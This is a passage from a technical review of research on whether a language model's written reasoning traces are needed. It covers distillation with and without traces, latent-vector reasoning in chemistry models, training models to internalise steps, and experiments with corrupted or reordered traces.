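| Solubility edit | Alter a molecule so that it dissolves more or less easily in water | None clear |
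| SMILES completion | Finish a cut-off string so that it describes a valid molecule | None clear |

A plausible reason for the large gains is that formula problems require counting and revision. CCCCO and CCOCC both have the formula C4H10O, but C=CCCO has two fewer hydrogens because of its double bond. The strings leave out the hydrogens, so a model can't count them directly. With a trace, it can draft a molecule, count the atoms and try again, whereas a model that has to answer at once can't revise what it has written. Completing a string, by contrast, is close to what a language model already does.

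Narayanan and colleagues offer a related explanation, that training strengthens certain behaviours where structured reasoning is useful. They had another model count four behaviours in the traces as training went on: checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. On the molecular-formula and functional-group tasks, both the counts and the length of the responses rose. On IUPAC names and reaction prediction, mainly the length rose, and on solubility edits and SMILES completion neither changed much. This pattern fits their explanation, but there are few independent cases. A single specialist model learned both of the tasks with large gains, so their similarity may come from shared training.

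### What the ether0 control leaves open

The control learned from answers produced by models that reasoned. A specialist might have needed a long trace to find a molecule that fits a formula, and the control then received the molecule. The control therefore tests whether a model can learn to produce such answers directly once reasoning has found them. A model that had to find its own answers without thoughts would probably have done worse, so the comparison may understate what reasoning contributed to the whole training process.

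Some of the control's data was also flawed. The R1 examples make up about 7% of the stage-three set, and many of them have wrong answers. Such an example can still demonstrate how to approach a problem if it includes the trace, but removing the trace leaves only the question and the wrong answer.

The two models also learned from very different amounts of text. The specialists could write up to 2,048 tokens per response, while a SMILES string usually takes a few dozen. It is hard to know which model this favoured. The control learned only from answers, so none of its training went into writing thoughts. But Narayanan and colleagues found one pass through the data sufficient for the reasoning model, and the control may have needed more.

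The biggest uncertainty is whether the control received the final round of reinforcement learning. Narayanan and colleagues say the two models had "otherwise identical settings", but they describe only distillation for the control. If the control skipped the final round and they compared it with the finished ether0, the gap would include the effects of both that round and the thoughts.

The solubility results are weak evidence against this. When Narayanan and colleagues merged the specialists into one model, accuracy fell on solubility edits and functional groups, and the final reinforcement learning restored it. On solubility edits, the finished ether0 should therefore have had an advantage over a control that stopped at distillation, but there was no clear gain. The evidence is weak because a model that learned only the answers may never have lost that accuracy.

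A separate experiment by Narayanan and colleagues bears on whether the quality of the thoughts matters. During the specialists' training, some traces began to include invented chemical names, broken formatting and stray text in other languages. The team distilled one general model with these traces left in and another with them filtered out, then put both through the final reinforcement learning. Filtering raised test accuracy by a few percentage points, although the two datasets were almost the same size. The filter also changed which answers the model saw, so better thoughts may not explain all of the improvement.

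### One teacher, two answers to every question

*When Does Reasoning Matter?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef et al., 2025) compared training with and without traces on a much larger scale. The teacher, Qwen3-235B, answered each question twice, once with thinking switched on and once with it switched off, producing 1.6 million pairs of answers. About 1.3 million pairs covered general topics, and the rest covered maths.

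The students were five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and no instruction training. One copy of each was trained on the answers with traces and another on the answers without them, and neither went through reinforcement learning. This setup removes the main doubt about the ether0 comparison.

However, these no-trace students learned from answers that the teacher gave with its thinking off, whereas the control for ether0 learned from answers that reasoning had produced. The thinking-off answers are probably wrong more often, especially in maths, so some of the reasoning students' advantage may come from better final answers in their training data. A third group of students, trained on the thinking-on answers with the traces deleted, would have separated the effect of better answers from the effect of the traces.

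The students trained without traces could still work through a problem in their visible solutions, as in the NoThinking experiment, because the teacher's answers to maths questions almost certainly contain steps even when its thinking is turned off.

Boizard and colleagues tested the students on 12 benchmarks, split by subject (maths or general) and by format (open-ended or multiple choice). After training on the general data, reasoning students with 3 billion parameters matched or came close to no-trace students with 14 billion on three of the four combinations. On the fourth, general multiple choice, which includes common-sense and basic science questions, the benefit of reasoning was smaller and less consistent, and below 1.5 billion parameters the no-trace students remained competitive.

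The maths result is expected given Sprague and colleagues' work on chain-of-thought prompts. The result on general open-ended questions is more surprising, because those questions test reading comprehension and instruction-following rather than calculation. The format of the question seems to matter as well as the subject.

Guessing explains part of the difference between formats. Suppose reasoning raises the share of questions a model can answer without guessing from 40% to 60%. On open-ended questions, its score rises by 20 points. On questions with four options, it also guesses a quarter of the remaining answers correctly, so its score rises by 15 points, from 55% to 70%. With two options, as in one of the common-sense benchmarks, the rise is 10 points. Guessing therefore reduces the measured gain on multiple-choice questions but can't eliminate it.

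Boizard and colleagues also varied the share of training examples that had traces. In this experiment, the students trained on the examples without traces first, then on those with traces. Accuracy on general multiple-choice questions stopped improving once a quarter of the examples had traces, but accuracy on open-ended maths was still rising at 100% for students of every size.

### Better weights or a better scratchpad

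Training on traces might improve the model's knowledge and habits in general, so that even its short answers get better, or it might only teach the model to write a trace that then helps with each new question. Two results from Boizard and colleagues favor different explanations.

In the first, they took student models that had already learned to reason and trained them further on maths answers without traces. These students at best did about as well as students that had never seen a trace, and the smaller ones often did worse. If the second round of training stopped them from writing traces, as fine-tuning did to several of Twist and colleagues' models, most of the benefit of learning to reason had depended on writing the trace. The second round might also have overwritten what they had learned.

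In the second, they mixed the two kinds of example from the start. When 25% to 50% of the examples had traces, students did clearly better at maths than those trained without any, but their answers stayed short on average. This suggests that learning from traces also improves short answers, though a minority of long responses might account for much of the improvement. Once more than half of the examples had traces, the students switched abruptly to long reasoning.

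### What the extra tokens buy

On open-ended questions, student models trained on reasoning traces took about 7 times as much compute to run as students of the same size trained without them. On general multiple-choice questions, they took 10 to 15 times as much compute and benefited less from the traces.

These figures help explain why a larger model trained without traces is often the better choice. The compute needed to produce a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a 3-billion-parameter student that writes 7 times as many tokens uses about as much compute as a 21-billion-parameter student without the extra tokens. A student trained without traces needs only 14 billion parameters to match the smaller student's accuracy, so it uses about a third less compute.

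A later version of the study, hosted on Hugging Face as *Scale or Reason?*, extends the tests to 18 benchmarks and compares students at equal amounts of computation. Reasoning is among the most efficient options only for students with at least 7 billion parameters on open-ended tasks. Even in those cases, including traces in 25% to 50% of the training data produces most of the gain.

For many of these tasks, then, a trace and a larger model are partly interchangeable. A small model may need its trace for a problem that a model five times its size can solve with a short written solution. But the accuracy of students trained without traces levelled off at a smaller size, so a larger model may not fully replace a trace on the hardest open-ended problems. The largest student had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

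### Writing programs for optimisation problems

In *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes*, Guan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the thinking block on a task that combines maths and code. The model reads a practical problem and writes a program that passes it to a solver, software that finds the best solution under given constraints.

In one example, a golf course has to transport at least 80 guests with as few carts as possible. A golf cart carries four guests, a pull cart carries one, and at most 60% of the carts can be golf carts. With $x$ golf carts and $y$ pull carts, the model has to arrive at:

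$$\min\; x + y \quad \text{subject to} \quad 4x + y \ge 80, \quad x \le 0.6(x+y), \quad x, y \text{ whole numbers}$$

The answer is 29 carts. Leaving out the requirement for whole numbers gives about 28.6.

Guan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, with rewards for the correct final answer and for the correct output format. The standard format is a thinking block, which contains the mathematical formulation, followed by a block of code. They compared it with a variant that goes straight to the code, both before and after reinforcement learning:

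| Benchmark | Before training: no block → block | After training: no block → block |
|---|---|---|
| MAMO EasyLP | 83.9% → 83.4% | 90.0% → 88.2% |
| NL4OPT | 59.2% → 80.0% | 76.3% → 84.1% |
| MAMO ComplexLP | 16.7% → 33.2% | 20.4% → 36.2% |
| IndustryOR | 15.0% → 27.0% | 18.0% → 31.0% |

Without the thinking block, the trained model loses over 40% of its score on the two hardest benchmarks but scores two points higher on the easiest one. Guan and colleagues suggest that the model may overthink simple problems, but the two-point gain could also be due to chance.

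Reinforcement learning did not create this dependence. The drop in score on MAMO ComplexLP was about 16 points both before and after training, and on NL4OPT it shrank from 21 points to 8. The scores from before training need some caution, because the paper's main comparison reports much lower ones for the same model, such as 66% on EasyLP. Reinforcement learning added 18 points on average over those lower scores, but about 4 over the scores in the table, which come from a version that also wrote a thinking block.

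It is also unclear whether the no-block variant was trained separately or was the finished model with a different prompt. If it was the finished model, it was working in an unfamiliar format as well as without the thinking step. The format reward was worth up to one point, as much as a correct answer, so training had strongly encouraged the model to open a thinking block every time.

The variant without the thinking block still writes out much of its working, because a solver program states each variable, the objective and each constraint on its own line. In the golf example, the code contains nearly the whole formulation. Guan and colleagues call the block an "essential internal workspace". Perhaps it helps on harder problems because, without it, the model has to declare the program's variables before working through the constraints that determine which ones it needs.

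The paper's human evaluation complicates that description. Two graduate students in mathematics graded 516 outputs from another benchmark, OptiBench, and judged the constraints correct in 59.7% of the trained model's programs but in only 26.4% of its written reasoning. In at least a third of the outputs, the program had the right constraints although the thinking did not, so the model either corrected a mistake or filled in a gap while writing the code. The graders may have held the reasoning to a stricter standard. The grades are also inconsistent, because a second analysis of the same sample counts 63.4% of outputs as fully correct, which should be impossible if only 59.7% have the right constraints. Still, a thinking block can evidently improve accuracy on hard problems without containing a correct formulation.

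The result of a comparison like this also depends on how well the researchers train the version that reasons. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports several ways of training Qwen3 to judge research ideas. On an independent test set, a version trained to answer directly scored 63.4%. Four versions trained to reason before answering scored 56.5%, 61.8%, 65.9% and 67.5%, which ranges from about 7 points below the direct version to about 4 points above it.

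### Internal vectors in place of text

All these comparisons remove both the written thoughts and the computation that goes with writing them. Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the computation and drop the text in *LatentChem*. They argue that language is a poor medium for chemistry, where properties such as solubility vary continuously.

LatentChem combines Qwen-3-8B with a separate network that encodes the molecule. During LatentChem's thinking phase, the result of each pass goes straight back in as a vector instead of becoming a token:

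$$h_{t+1} = z_t + \text{FFN}(\text{LN}(z_t))$$

Here $z_t$ is the internal state at the end of one pass, $h_{t+1}$ is the input to the next, LN rescales the values and FFN is a small trained network. After each step, a component called ChemUpdater uses the vectors produced so far to revise the model's representation of the molecule. The vectors link one pass to the next, as written tokens do, but they produce no readable text.

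Training had four stages. The model learned first from answers alone and then from answers with written reasoning, using about 14,000 examples in all. In the third stage, Ye and colleagues trained the components that handle the vectors. The fourth stage was reinforcement learning, which rewarded valid, correct and properly formatted answers but did not reward brevity. By the end, the model had stopped writing out its reasoning. It processed its vectors, printed a single full stop or colon, and gave the answer.

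Ye and colleagues compared this system with a baseline that had the same molecule encoder and the same reinforcement learning but reasoned in text. They report a win rate that ignores ties:

$$R = \frac{\text{wins}}{\text{wins} + \text{losses}}$$

LatentChem won 59.9% of the untied questions on the main benchmark, ChemCoTBench. Averaged across all the benchmarks, it used about a tenth as many steps, counting both vectors and tokens. This win rate leaves out ties, so it doesn't show how large the advantage is. If 920 of the 1,120 questions were ties, LatentChem would have about 120 wins and 80 losses, a net gain on fewer than 4% of the questions. With no ties, the net gain would be about 20%.

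The scores on molecule optimisation are easier to interpret. The model has to alter a molecule to improve one of six properties, such as its solubility or its predicted activity against a certain protein. These are the average success rates over the six:

| Version | Written reasoning | Vectors | Reinforcement learning | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | No | No | No | 63.2% |
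| Answers with reasoning | Yes | No | No | 54.2% |
| Text baseline | Yes | No | Yes | 71.0% |
| LatentChem | Dropped during training | Yes | Yes | 80.7% |

Before reinforcement learning, the version trained only on answers did better on all six properties than the one trained to reason in writing. On solubility, the scores were 78% and 69%. This agrees with ether0, where the thoughts did not clearly help with solubility edits, although the models and training methods were quite different.

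It also suggests another possible reason why LatentChem stopped writing out its reasoning. If written reasoning lowers the success rate on these tasks, responses that skip it will earn more reward on average, and reinforcement learning will favour them whether or not the vectors do anything useful. Ye and colleagues instead see the change as a sign that vectors suit chemistry better than language.

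### Text or computation

Ye and colleagues tested whether the vectors matter by replacing the first few with random noise. Performance generally fell as they replaced more, so the vectors influence the answer. But noise is unfamiliar input, so it might disrupt the answer even if the original vectors carried little useful information.

In the second, more informative test, the model had fewer than six vector steps and began writing out its reasoning again without being told to. This fits the idea that the two kinds of reasoning can replace each other. It could also be a leftover from earlier stages of training, when the model wrote out whatever reasoning the vectors did not yet cover.

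Without ChemUpdater, LatentChem still reasoned in vectors but succeeded on 68.7% of the optimisation tasks, slightly below the 71.0% for written reasoning. It outperformed written reasoning only with ChemUpdater, which let it revise its representation of the molecule as it reasoned. The text baseline could not do this, so LatentChem's lead may owe more to repeated access to the molecule than to the change from words to vectors.

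On questions with a single correct answer, such as predicting the product of a reaction, vectors and text performed about equally well. LatentChem's win rates on the three benchmarks with such questions were 50.0%, 48.4% and 52.9%. On two of these, the answers-only version also roughly matched the text baseline, at 50.5% and 50.6%, although it had neither vectors nor reinforcement learning. Written reasoning apparently gave this model no advantage on those two, so matching the text baseline there is weak evidence about whether vectors can replace useful reasoning. Absolute accuracy on reaction prediction was modest.

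The highest win rates are also misleading, because the text baseline was bad at describing molecules. On ChEBI-20, where the task is to describe a molecule in words, LatentChem beat the baseline on 85.3% of untied questions, but plain Qwen-3-8B, with no chemistry training and no molecule encoder, beat it on 74.9%.

LatentChem's advantage was also smaller at other sizes. Its win rate on ChemCoTBench against text baselines of the same size was 59.9% with 8 billion parameters, but 52.4% with 4 billion and 51.8% with 14 billion.

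LatentChem's evidence is therefore strongest on molecule optimisation, where an 8-billion-parameter model without readable reasoning clearly outperformed one that reasoned in text, so that level of performance did not require text. It is less certain whether the extra computation was needed, because the comparison lacks a version trained on answers alone and then given the same reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added 17 points to the score of the version with written reasoning. A similar gain would take the answers-only version from 63% to about 80%, level with LatentChem, without any thinking phase.

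## Teaching a model to do the steps without writing them

LatentChem kept a thinking phase but ran it in vectors instead of text. Other researchers try to remove most or all of the thinking phase by training a model to do the computation in its forward passes, which they call internalisation. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict definition, under which new weights internalise a step-by-step procedure if they produce the same final answer as the procedure on every possible input, in less time. Experiments on language models can only check a sample of problems, and the answers often differ on unfamiliar ones.

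### From hidden layers to gradual removal

The idea predates reasoning models. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) trained a teacher to write out its steps, recorded its internal states, and trained a second model to predict those states from the question alone. A student then answered from the predicted states. GPT-2 Medium reached 22% on GSM8K this way, compared with 17% after training on answers alone and 44% with written steps. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced a simpler method, which trains a model to write its steps, then keeps training it while gradually deleting the steps from the beginning until none remain. For 12 × 34, the model first learns to write 48 + 360 before the answer, then only the later part of that sum, and finally just 408. Mistral 7B reached 51% on GSM8K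 with no visible steps, compared with 38% after training on answers alone and 68% with written steps.

Training Mistral on the steps raised its accuracy by 13 points, from 38% to 51%, even when it didn't write them out. Writing them out added another 17 points, bringing accuracy to 68%. The steps were about 20 tokens long, roughly a hundredth of the length of what a small reasoning model now writes on the same problems.

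Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, removed the written reasoning all at once instead of gradually. They had Llama-2-70B answer questions with the help of intermediate text, kept the answers on which several attempts agreed, and trained the model on those answers alone. Its accuracy at joining the last letters of words rose from 30% to 98%. Training on the model's own direct answers raised it to 69.5%, so much of the gain came from practising the task. The method did not transfer the ability to solve complex maths problems that required a chain of thought.

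### How masked self-distillation works

Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, applied the idea to reasoning models with long traces, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The teacher and the student start as copies of the same model:

1. The original model answers each training problem with thinking on. The team keeps the problems it gets right.
2. They cut each trace after 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of its length, using one percentage for each training run.
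3. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, reads the question and the part of the trace before the cut. The student has thinking off and reads only the question.
4. The student writes its own response. At every token, training moves its probabilities towards those the teacher gives for the same position.

"Masked" has yet another meaning here: the masked part of the trace never enters the student's context at all.

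A teacher given the first 70% of a trace tends to write the remaining 30%. A student trained to imitate it should also write only the end of a trace, and has to make up for the missing beginning somehow. When the teacher is given the whole trace, it writes only the visible solution, and the student learns to do the same.

The training objective is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

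$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\sum_{v} \pi_S(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(v \mid x, z_{\le k}, y_{<t})}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the student's own response, $z_{\le k}$ is the part of the trace that only the teacher sees, and $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens a probability of nearly 50% each and a third token a probability of 1 in 10,000. A student that always picks the first token has a loss of about 0.69. A student that gives the first two 40% each and the third 20% has a loss of about 1.34. Ignoring one of the teacher's likely tokens adds less to the loss than writing one the teacher would almost never write, so the student tends to settle on one style of response.

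Masked self-distillation trains the student on text it generates itself, including its mistakes, and gives it feedback on every token. Ordinary fine-tuning would instead train the student only to reproduce the teacher's text from the cut onwards.

### Results in maths

Kalwar and colleagues trained the maths students on GSM8K and also tested them on harder problems. The table gives accuracy in percent and then average response length in tokens for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three runs:

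| Version | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, thinking on | 94.2 / 2,332 | 76.9 / 5,137 | 61.1 / 18,190 |
| Original, thinking off | 86.1 / 258 | 75.2 / 1,051 | 18.9 / 5,552 |
| Trained, nothing masked | 93.5 / 1,061 | 78.9 / 3,340 | 46.7 / 12,598 |
| Trained, 30% masked | 92.7 / 1,961 | 74.9 / 4,722 | 54.4 / 14,673 |
| Trained, 70% masked | 92.9 / 1,124 | 75.9 / 3,080 | 44.4 / 13,146 |
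| Trained, all masked | 91.4 / 302 | 74.1 / 763 | 17.8 / 1,609 |

With the whole trace masked, the student scored within three points of the original on GSM8K while writing about an eighth as much text. But the original already scored 86.1% with thinking off, so training added only about five points. For Qwen3-8B it added 12, raising the thinking-off score from 80.7% to 92.8%. The remaining 300 or so tokens are a visible solution that almost certainly contains working, as nearly all thinking-off responses to GSM8K did in the tests by Lei and colleagues. The students probably learned to write better short solutions rather than to do the steps silently.

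The improvement did not carry over to harder problems. On AIME, the fully masked student scored 17.8%, about the same as the original with thinking off. On MATH-500, all the trained versions came close to the original's score with thinking on, but so did the original with thinking off, so these scores are weak evidence of internalisation. The thinking-on score of 77% is also suspiciously low, since an older 7B model scored 90% on MATH-500 in tests by Zhang and colleagues. If the scoring rejected many correct answers, the versions would look more alike than they are.

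The version with nothing masked is the most useful control. Its teacher had read no more than the student, so the student had no missing beginning to make up for, yet its GSM8K responses were less than half as long as the original's. It also did about as well as the 70% version on all three tests, with responses of similar length. Kalwar and colleagues suggest that reverse KL happened to settle on a short style of response. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proposes that internalisation may explain why traces get shorter in other self-distillation experiments. That may be right in some cases, but shorter traces are weak evidence of internalisation when they also occur with nothing masked.

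### Graph colouring and Countdown

In graph colouring, the model has to give each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points share one. The training problems had 10 points, 18 connections and needed three or four colours. The harder test graphs had 30 connections and needed six. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, again as accuracy and length:

| Version | Familiar graphs | Harder graphs |
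|---|---|---|
| Original, thinking on | 91.9 / 6,185 | 45.4 / 15,489 |
| Original, thinking off | 29.2 / 1,576 | 13.7 / 1,254 |
| Trained, nothing masked | 92.3 / 6,369 | 46.7 / 12,439 |
| Trained, 30% masked | 95.8 / 4,112 | 71.1 / 9,384 |
| Trained, 70% masked | 97.5 / 3,274 | 79.5 / 6,906 |
| Trained, all masked | 11.5 / 67 | 10.5 / 66 |

Masking clearly mattered here. The 70% version beat the original on both sets with about half the text, while the unmasked version hardly changed. Kalwar and colleagues attribute the gains on harder graphs to training the student on its own responses, but the unmasked version had that training too. The masked versions more likely improved because their teacher had more information. The team kept only traces that led to correct answers, so a teacher given 70% of a trace had most of a successful attempt to work from.

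It is harder to say whether the student does the missing 70% internally. GPT-5-mini judged that between 94% and 100% of the masked students' traces started abruptly, as if mid-thought, compared with none of the original's. But a student could learn this style from its teacher without doing any of the earlier work.

One sample response from a 70% version opens with colours for eight of the ten points, seven of which match its final answer. The student wrote these colours one after another and could read the earlier ones as it went. Its final answer is exactly what you get by taking the points in order and giving each the lowest-numbered colour not already used by a neighbour. The student may therefore still be writing out its steps rather than computing silently, using a few tokens per point instead of paragraphs of discussion.

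There is little sign of internalisation in Countdown, where the model has to combine three or four two-digit numbers to reach a target. The versions with 30% to 70% masked matched the original's accuracy but saved only a few hundred tokens. With five numbers, they again matched its accuracy but wrote more than the original.

### Necessary for the task or for the weights

A model may need a reasoning trace for a task that it could be retrained to do without one. For models of a certain size and design, the task itself requires a trace only if no weights would let such a model succeed without it. One retrained model that succeeds without a trace is enough to show that the task doesn't require one, although the model may still need it with its original weights.

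Kalwar and colleagues' comparison with ordinary fine-tuning provides a clear case. They trained Qwen3-4B on the teacher's graph-colouring text from the same cut points, with these accuracies:

| Part masked and method | Familiar graphs | Harder graphs | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, fine-tuning | 88.7% | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| All, reverse KL | 11.5% | 10.5% | 87.0% |
| 70%, fine-tuning | 94.2% | 52.7% | 68.5% |
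| 70%, reverse KL | 97.5% | 79.5% | 87.7% |

The model fine-tuned with everything masked wrote only 68 tokens, barely more than the list of colours, and solved 88.7% of the familiar graphs. It can't have memorised them, because there are about 1.7 trillion ways to place 18 connections among 10 labelled points. So a separate trace isn't necessary for a model of this size to solve most graphs of this kind.

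The original model still needed its trace. It solved 91.9% of the graphs with the trace, and the fine-tuned copy solved 88.7% without one, so at least 80.6% of the graphs were solved by both. With thinking off, the original solved only 29.2%. So on at least 51% of the graphs, the original succeeded with its trace and failed without it, while the copy succeeded without one. The models sampled their answers, so the exact graphs would vary between runs, but the gap is far too large to be noise.

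Because the answer is a list, the copy can read the colours it has already assigned while choosing the next one, which it could not do if the answer were a single number. The copy solved only 11.4% of the harder graphs, against 45.4% for the original with thinking on, so it had not learned the original's more general method. On GSM8K it ran to the length limit and got no answers right. By Tsilivis and colleagues' definition, the copy has matched the original's results on one kind of problem but has not internalised its procedure.

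Tsilivis and colleagues found the same weakness in a much simpler task. Small transformers had to track a counter that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, through up to 25 additions. They failed when trained on answers alone but succeeded when trained with every intermediate value written out. After the written values were gradually removed, many models still succeeded without writing any. But these models were much less reliable on sequences whose numbers added up to unusual totals, a problem that models writing out the values rarely had.

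Some of the successful models had only one layer, too few to do 25 additions one after another, so they must have used a shortcut, perhaps adding all the numbers at once and then taking the remainder. Wider models also did better than deeper ones with about the same number of parameters. "Internalisation" is therefore slightly misleading, since the retrained model may compute the answer quite differently from the way the written steps do. Its success shows that the task can be done without the written steps, but not that the original model was already doing the same thing silently.

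A model can also need written steps to learn a task that it can later do without them. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a simplified one-layer transformer and a problem called hidden parity, in which the model must tell whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Learning this from answers alone is computationally hard. The transformer learns it efficiently when training starts with written steps and gradually removes them, and it then answers in a single pass.

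### When internalisation fails

A failed attempt to train a model to do the steps without writing them is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because it tests only one student and one training method. Proving that a task requires a trace would mean showing that no possible set of weights could do the task without one, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues aim to do for certain problems with their depth arguments.

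A model that fails to learn multiplication without written steps under one training method may succeed under another. With the 2023 method, GPT-2 Small got only 10% of five-digit multiplications right, while GPT-2 Medium, which has twice as many layers, got 96%. Deng and colleagues suggested that the smaller model might have too few layers. The following year, the same small model reached 95% with gradual removal, and 99% on nine-digit numbers. The random seed can also decide the outcome. In one of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their seed, the model learned to answer without steps, and in the other it did not.

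*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examines a two-layer model that reached 100% on four-digit multiplication after training that gradually removed the written steps. Ordinary fine-tuning stayed below 1%, even with 12 layers. The successful model's first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the products at different positions in the text, and its second layer collects the products needed for each digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues also got a model to learn multiplication without any written steps, by training it to keep a running sum in its internal states. The network was large enough from the start, but ordinary fine-tuning failed to find the solution.

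The same applies to graph colouring. Reverse KL with everything masked scored 11.5%, and Kalwar and colleagues concluded that full internalisation was not feasible in this domain. But the same model reached 88.7% on the familiar graphs after fine-tuning, so its size was not the obstacle there. Fine-tuning also involved much more training, with 30,000 steps of 16 examples, while reverse KL used 200 steps of 16 questions, with eight responses to each. Kalwar and colleagues report that the reverse-KL training had converged, so running it for longer might not have helped.

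A weak student is another possible cause. *Masked Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati, ICML 2026) uses Qwen3-4B to teach Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model an eighth of its size. Some students train on the teacher's full trace and solution. Others learn to produce the solution from the question and 0, 100 or 1,000 tokens of the trace. The study covers GSM8K and Countdown, and compares reverse KL with fine-tuning.

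In such a design, the student with 0 tokens could do badly for reasons other than the missing trace. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models with up to 3 billion parameters do not consistently benefit from long traces, so a 0.5B student might do badly even with the whole trace. The students trained on full traces are therefore an essential baseline. *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues) likewise reports that reasoning models can distil their own reasoning into nearly direct answers, but that direct distillation into weaker models often fails.

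But small students sometimes succeed. In another experiment from *Masked Self-Distillation*, Qwen3-8B taught a 1.7B student graph colouring with 30% to 70% of the trace masked. The student scored 30 to 40 points higher than the untrained 1.7B model with thinking on, and wrote far less.

Some tasks seem harder to internalise than others. Tsilivis and colleagues had less success with counters that wrap around at 11 or 13 than with ones that wrap around at 14, 15 or 16. They suspect this is because 11 and 13 are prime. A smaller network can track a count up to 15 as a count up to 3 and a count up to 5, but a prime can't be split this way.

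Teaching models to do the steps internally has so far not worked well for competition maths. Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Internalization Fails*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B and found that gradual removal brought little benefit. These traces are long and vary from problem to problem, so there is no fixed routine to absorb, as there is in long multiplication. Students trained on traces cut off after a set number of tokens compensated by writing more text after the reasoning. Better methods may still narrow the gap. Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026), in *LoRi*, matched broad statistical patterns in the teacher's internal states instead of copying each state, and came close to the accuracy of written steps on several maths benchmarks.

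## Distilling wrong, reordered or shortened traces

Masked self-distillation varies how much of a trace the teacher can read. In other experiments, researchers falsify, scramble or shorten the traces a student learns to write, or blank out words in them, and then measure the student's accuracy. If a student gains as much from damaged traces as from intact ones, the traces' usefulness didn't depend on what the damage destroyed.

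### Steps that come after the answer

*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) describes an early version of this test on commonsense multiple-choice questions. Mistral-7B wrote an explanation for each training question, averaging 36 tokens. Three small student models (GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B) then learned to write the explanation either before or after the answer.

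A student that answers first can't work out the answer from an explanation it has yet to write, and it can stop before writing one. Yet answering first gave the best results for all three students on all three datasets. These are averages over the nine combinations, compared with 64.9% for students that learned from answers alone:

| Explanation in the training data | Before the answer | After the answer |
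|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.9% | 73.2% |
| All words shuffled | 32.7% | 72.0% |
| Only the 15 most influential tokens | not tested | 74.2% |
| The same 15 tokens, shuffled | not tested | 73.8% |

When the explanation came after the answer, a few relevant words in any order were enough to improve the student's accuracy. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can pitch a baseball faster, the influential tokens included "more", "strength", "throw" and "faster". Words that only resembled the answer in meaning gave no improvement (64.8%). The relevant words probably helped because they connect the question to its answer, while a single answer letter gives a student little to learn from.

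Wadhwa and colleagues also replaced random tokens in the explanations with blanks. When the explanation came before the answer, accuracy barely changed with up to about 20% of the tokens blanked, fell quickly above 40%, and at 60% was lower than with no explanation. When the explanation came after the answer, students still gained until more than 60% of it was blank, and then did about as well as those trained on answers alone.

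Much of the fall in accuracy among students that explained first probably comes from failing to answer at all, so it is weak evidence that they needed the content of the explanation to reach the answer. After training on heavily blanked explanations, they often wrote blanks up to the length limit. Students trained on shuffled explanations before the answer scored between 21% and 45% on QuaRel, below the 50% expected from guessing between its two options.

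These results may also not carry over to maths, because the questions need little calculation. Sprague and colleagues found that written steps add little on such tasks.

### Correct and incorrect traces

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) tests whether the steps in a trace have to be correct. It uses reading questions that a fixed rule can break into two steps. In one example, the passage lists a man's employers with dates, and the question is who else employed him while he worked at Haigazian University. The correct trace names the time relation ("during") and then quotes the fact that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The incorrect trace names a wrong relation and quotes a wrong fact, but it ends with the same correct answer.

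| Student and dataset | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp QA | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp QA | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp QA | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO QA | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO QA | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI QA | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI QA | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

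Incorrect traces did better than correct ones in three of the seven rows, so correct traces are not reliably better here. However, correct traces clearly beat no trace in only one row, and if they rarely help on these tasks, the comparison can't show much about what makes a trace helpful.

The students trained on wrong traces also differed less from those trained on correct traces than the training data did. On CoTemp QA, the small students trained on wrong facts still quoted the right fact 57% and 74% of the time. On MARCO QA, they quoted it more often than the students trained on correct traces.

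Bhambri and colleagues report that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. This is a share of all test problems, so it can be low simply because correct traces are rare, and it is not evidence of a weak link between traces and answers. On bAbI QA, the trace and the answer were both correct on 22.6% of problems. The students quoted the right fact on only 24.7%, so at least nine in ten of the fully correct traces came with a correct answer. That is no better than the students' overall accuracy of 94%, so there is little sign that correct traces made correct answers more likely.

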